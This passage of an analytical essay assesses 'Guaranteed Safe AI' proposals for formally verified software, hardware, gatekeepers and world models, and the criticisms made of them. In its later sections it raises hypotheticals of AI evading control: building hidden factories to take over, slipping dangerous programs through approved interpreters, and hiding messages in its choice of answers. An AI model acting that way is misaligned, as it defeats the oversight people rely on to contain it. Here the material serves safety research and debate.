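In his talk Tegmark quoted the higher figures. That is reasonable for this purpose, because a user can run all nine models and keep whatever passes the checker. The models did better at the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, where the success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 96% about a year later. (The 96% also combines several models. The best single model reached 89%.)

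But the tasks were small. Most required a single function, and a typical solution was under 100 lines. The researchers inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

A program can pass the checker and still come with almost no guarantee. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found this in *Verified but Vacuous* when they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for writing verified programs. On one set of simple tasks, Dafny's checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no formal guarantee about their output, and only 1.9% included one that referred to a separate specification. The checker had confirmed little more than basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops.

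A program can meet its formal specification and still be useless if the specification is too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets it, even when the list is 5, 3, 7.

Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of specifications, with AI helping. This is sensible, because AI does much worse when it also has to write the specification. Vempaty and colleagues tested a system that does the whole job, including the specification, on 687 programming problems in Rust. It succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. The best previously published figure was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5, but the procedures differed too much for a fair comparison. Of the programs from their system that passed verification, 14.8% still failed hidden tests.

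Researchers are now moving on to larger programs. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build entire verified software repositories, and gives credit only when an agent proves every part of the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that agents can rewrite a program to run faster and prove that the new version is equivalent to the original. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new version inherits any mistakes in the original. Tegmark said in November 2025 that his group was verifying the messaging app Signal.

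Success in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to systems like these. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and once a checker has accepted a proof of it, no more work is needed. For a messaging app, people have to decide what "secure" means in every situation that matters, and describe the phone and other software it relies on. They also need a new proof whenever a programmer changes the code in a way that affects the old one. People have done this for a few important programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". Better theorem provers will make the proofs much easier to produce, but they help less with deciding what to prove.

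Goldhaber and Omohundro were too hopeful about how quickly the world's software would become more secure. In one optimistic scenario, people would fine-tune Meta's next Llama model in 2025 to write verified software, and software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear" worldwide. Instead, the number of newly discovered flaws surged in 2026.

Provable hardware is further behind. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed a framework for it and formal models of tamper detection as open problems. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested starting with the design of a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. A reader who had declined to co-author the Guaranteed Safe AI paper offered to bet up to $10,000 that by the end of 2026 the project would have either failed or not been attempted. He called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". The synthesiser's tamper sensors would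 need a similar proof, against better-equipped attackers.

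## Whether proofs can cover the real world

Omohundro's third claim, that people can rely only on formal proof, rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem. In 2024 he told critics that the theorem implies any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. It would follow that a system without such a proof has a flaw, and he expects powerful AIs to find it.

### What Gödel's theorem guarantees

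The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that in first-order logic, the usual formal language of mathematics, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a finite proof from those axioms. To apply this theorem to a physical device, an engineer must first describe the device in axioms, and the description usually fits many possible devices besides the real one. If the real device is safe but another device that fits the description is not, no proof of safety from those axioms exists.

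Even a perfectly described program can be safe without there being a proof that it is. Suppose a program works through every possible proof in standard mathematics and opens a valve if it ever finds a contradiction. If mathematics is consistent, the valve stays shut forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the standard axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the valve stays shut either.

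Nobody builds valves like that, and a computer with finite memory avoids the problem because it has a finite number of states. A checker could in principle go through them all, and the record of the check would be a proof. But 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A phone has billions of bits, so a proof of this kind may be far too long to write down.

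Omohundro's answer is to design systems whose proofs are short. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation ma = −kx, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. A simulation shows where the weight goes only for as long as the simulation runs. But the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from rest. One line of algebra covers all future time. (It covers an ideal spring that nobody pushes.)

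Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the 2023 paper with some sympathy, pointed out that failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous. It would show this only if people had specified exactly the safety properties they need and had unlimited computing power to search for a proof. He thought they would more likely require too much, so that safe systems fail, or too little, so that dangerous ones pass.

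The theorem doesn't support the claim that unproven systems are flawed. Omohundro's practical argument is better. Attackers look for inputs that nobody tested, and a proof covers every input that the model allows. This is a good reason to want proofs where possible, but it doesn't show that a well-tested and closely watched system without one will fail.

### Defining the rules

McCluskey had mentioned refusing to help terrorists spread viruses as a relatively basic property to ask for. A critic replied that nobody can yet define "virus" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs, and that "terrorist" and "help" are harder still. Even "dog" is too hard, because a picture 1,024 pixels square contains about 3.1 million colour values, and a formal definition would have to turn these into the probability that the picture shows a dog. The best substitute anyone has is a neural network trained on pictures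 of dogs, but a specification that used one would contain the sort of opaque system it was supposed to constrain.

Omohundro answers that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He wants every program to come with a proof that it never reads or writes outside its own memory, never leaks private data and never gets stuck in an endless loop. For dangerous equipment, he would begin with digital versions of existing safety codes, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's rules for biohazard laboratories.

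Omohundro is right about memory errors, which have the same precise definition in every program. But he also counts the rule that robots and cars shouldn't harm humans as simple, and "harm" is at least as hard to define formally as "dog". Existing safety codes are a better starting point, though they are written for trained people who fill the gaps with judgement. A machine can more easily check that two officers signed a form than that they took reasonable care.

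Another critic asked how anyone could prove that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through ordinary requests. The proof would have to cover every other system on the internet. Omohundro would instead have the server's owner prove that the server withstands any request. That specification is much more manageable, but it protects only the servers whose owners have replaced their software with a proven version.

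### Proofs about physical things

In the most detailed criticism, published in 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have only rough symbolic descriptions of the physical world. NASA used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software was free of certain bugs, but not that every transistor would work or that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

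Biology is much harder to model. Dickson thought that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would take about a billion terabytes.

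Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. People cross about five million of them, and some have stood for centuries, although nobody has a complete model of any of them. Engineers have design rules, tables of material strengths and a good idea of where their equations apply. An AI could write those rules in Lean and prove that a new design follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

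This answers Dickson's suggestion that guarantees about physical things could hold only roughly and for short periods. But another reader pointed out that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants much better models to deal with them. The bridges therefore show that his method is useful, but not that it can stop such adversaries, which is what he most needs it to do.

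Omohundro gives a good example of the danger himself, an attack called Rowhammer. A program reads the same memory cells over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells, and an attacker can use this to steal cryptographic keys. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros would miss the attack. Omohundro would model the electronics too and have AI rewrite programs so that they never produce the dangerous patterns of access. That should work for Rowhammer, which engineers already understand. For effects that nobody has discovered, he relies on the known laws of physics, which he argues cover everything at everyday energies. But engineers can rarely calculate a device's behaviour from those laws and mostly use approximations suited to each case.

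Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Omohundro would track each part from manufacture with records that anyone can verify. Buyers would then have to trust the equipment that makes the records, so that equipment would need its own proofs and inspections.

### Approved lists and cautious models

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, made a similar case in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. If the proof is instead about a model of the world, he said, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the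 world. He thought proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that gatekeepers check actions, not weights, and that the DNA synthesiser would only compare requests with a list approved by a biosafety board. Both replies are sound. But Hatfield-Dodds had read the 2023 paper correctly, because Tegmark and Omohundro did describe a design AI that would make only things that were "provably safe for humans". The approved list is a more modest and more believable proposal, but researchers who need a new sequence would have to wait for the board's decision.

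Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that people would settle for AI that only answers formal questions. Someone will turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action. Omohundro's checks are meant for that case, since they apply to the agent's actions. He has a weaker answer to the commercial part of the objection, which is that much valuable work has no formal specification and companies will use unrestricted AI for it if they can.

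Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that an inexact model of the world can still support a guarantee if it errs on the side of caution. For example, if a model correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without knowing the exact temperature.

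Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. She says one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and checking whether any pair would let the virus in. Because the test errs on the side of caution, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It needs far less computing than Dickson's simulation, though Ammann concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is too hard for current technology. The test also covers only infection, so it would not reject a gene for a poison.

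Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but not chatbots. She also wants monitors to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a safer backup if they find any. Hatfield-Dodds, replying below her essay, called the programme "vaporware" and said that nobody would need monitors if they had a guarantee. That is unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the world model being accurate, which is what the monitors check. His stronger objection is that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that the method is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful general AI when they argue that it is necessary.

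### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent as a language model that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

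Real agents have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle. But if an agent remembers L numbers, each between 0 and B, a tester who can only watch it respond may need (B + 1)^L + L − 1 observations. For 20 single-digit numbers, that is more than 10^20. Reading the agent's code doesn't help in the worst case. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

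Omohundro had answered this kind of objection in 2024. He doesn't need to verify every possible program, because people can design the ones they use to be verifiable, and the gatekeeper can refuse everything else. Franco and Gershenson prove that no checker can block every version of a dangerous program and also let everything else through. Omohundro's gatekeeper only has to do the blocking, so the theorem doesn't make it less safe. It does make it less useful, because it will turn away some safe actions.

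Their results are a bigger problem for approved lists. If the list includes an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, an agent can give it a dangerous program as data without using an unapproved tool. Web browsers and AI chips can run programs for their users. Approved lists therefore work best on machines that do one narrow job, such as DNA synthesisers, which can't run users' programs.

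Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe system. In their simplest example, one agent only sends a number, and another does something dangerous only if it receives that number. A stricter specification would rule out the second agent by requiring it to behave safely whatever messages it receives. But in another example, neither agent ever runs a dangerous program, whatever it receives, and the two programs they run still form a dangerous one when joined. Similarly, a customer of the synthesiser might order two approved pieces of DNA and join them afterwards, so the board would have to consider combinations as well as single sequences.

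Engineers already have trouble verifying large combinations of parts. In computer chips, where formal verification is common, one team needed 7.5 hours of computing to prove that a circuit for dividing numbers was correct, and designers still test whole chips mainly by simulation. Omohundro expects AI to make it possible to prove whole chips correct. He argues that designers must have reasons for thinking that a whole chip works, and that a formal proof is typically only four to ten times as long as an informal one. His argument may well hold for a chip that one company designs, but it is much less likely to hold for agents with different owners, because nobody has an informal argument that the whole collection is safe. Franco and Gershenson conclude only that people can't verify safety completely, not that people can't build safe agents.

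### Assumptions inside the proofs

Much of Omohundro's hardware depends on cryptography, and he acknowledges that most cryptography depends on mathematical problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be. Cryptographers add this belief to their proofs as an axiom, and if it is false, the results they proved from it are no longer guaranteed. Omohundro considers the assumptions behind public-key cryptography, which the synthesiser uses for its digital signatures, especially "dicey". Some cryptography needs no such assumptions, but he notes that it is less convenient to use.

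Some of these assumptions already fail against quantum computers. RSA, a widely used public-key system, depends on factoring big numbers being hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer factor them quickly.

In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacement standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and Omohundro thought there was still a lot of worry about the new standards.

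ML-DSA is a standard for digital signatures, so a synthesiser might well use it. Anyone who found a fast way to solve the lattice problems behind it could sign any sequence in the board's name. The proof of the machine's design would still pass every check, because its logic would still be valid. Omohundro recommends using as few unproven assumptions as possible, and choosing standard ones that many people have tested. A designer could also require two signatures that depend on unrelated problems. These measures lower the risk, but people would still have to rely on their judgement about which problems are hard.

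### Outside the protected infrastructure

The outside enforcement in Omohundro's second claim works only where people have installed it. One critic said that an AI trying to take over could start with a few good robots and build its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro called this "potentially huge". His designs for a safe final state require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that is the most dangerous.

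He suggests that networks of sensors could look for hidden facilities. Countries might accept them on their territory if they had proof that the sensors would report only specified signs of a violation. He admits that he doesn't yet understand how this would work out. Even perfect sensors can report only from places where people have installed them. The objection shows that outside enforcement may not be enough, though not that it is unnecessary. This makes well-aligned AIs that wouldn't try to escape enforcement more valuable.

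Omohundro is pessimistic that provably secure systems will be in place in time. He would have preferred a world without advanced AI, a long pause, or a few tightly regulated government laboratories, but he thinks it is too late for any of these. By 2024 a capable open model could run on a $90 computer. He expects governments and companies to replace their insecure systems only after large AI-powered attacks, and wants detailed plans to be ready by then. A reader answered that businesses already pay for secure hardware that comes without any proof, so a working example of hardware with a proof might sell before a disaster. That seems a better plan, since people rebuilding after an attack will be in a hurry, which makes untried designs risky.

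Somebody would also have to make the rules compulsory everywhere. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards, but the drug regulators they take as a model are national, and no world regulator exists for AI chips. McCluskey gave the strategy about a 50% chance of greatly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that would happen. Dalrymple gave up on such coordination.

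Whoever writes the rules would have great power. A proof shows only that a machine follows its specification, and one critic asked what would stop somebody from proving that a plane will fly into any building its owner chooses. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a hierarchy of contracts, with one at the top that might encode "basic human values". They say that society would agree on the standards, but they don't say how, or what happens when countries disagree. Machines that physically can't break a rule also can't make an exception when the rule is wrong. Ammann sees an advantage in a written specification because the public could read and debate it, whereas nobody can read a model's values in its weights. That would help people find bad rules, but they would still need the power to change them.

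A problem with training bothered McCluskey most. If chips run only proven code, nobody can train a new neural network on them, because training means running a network that nobody has proved anything about. He thought developers might get around this by proving that nothing about the network can leave the training run until it has passed its safety check. But they then couldn't experiment with a failed network to find out what was wrong with it.

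The 2025 version of Omohundro's proposal eases this problem because it accepts opaque networks and checks their actions. The proof would then have to show that the chip confines the network, which is simpler than proving what the network has learned. The network must still send out answers, though, and a clever one might hide messages in its choice of answer. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the sole correct one, so the network can choose only whether to give it. This would work for some problems in mathematics and engineering, but not for writing an essay or designing a drug, where many answers are acceptable.
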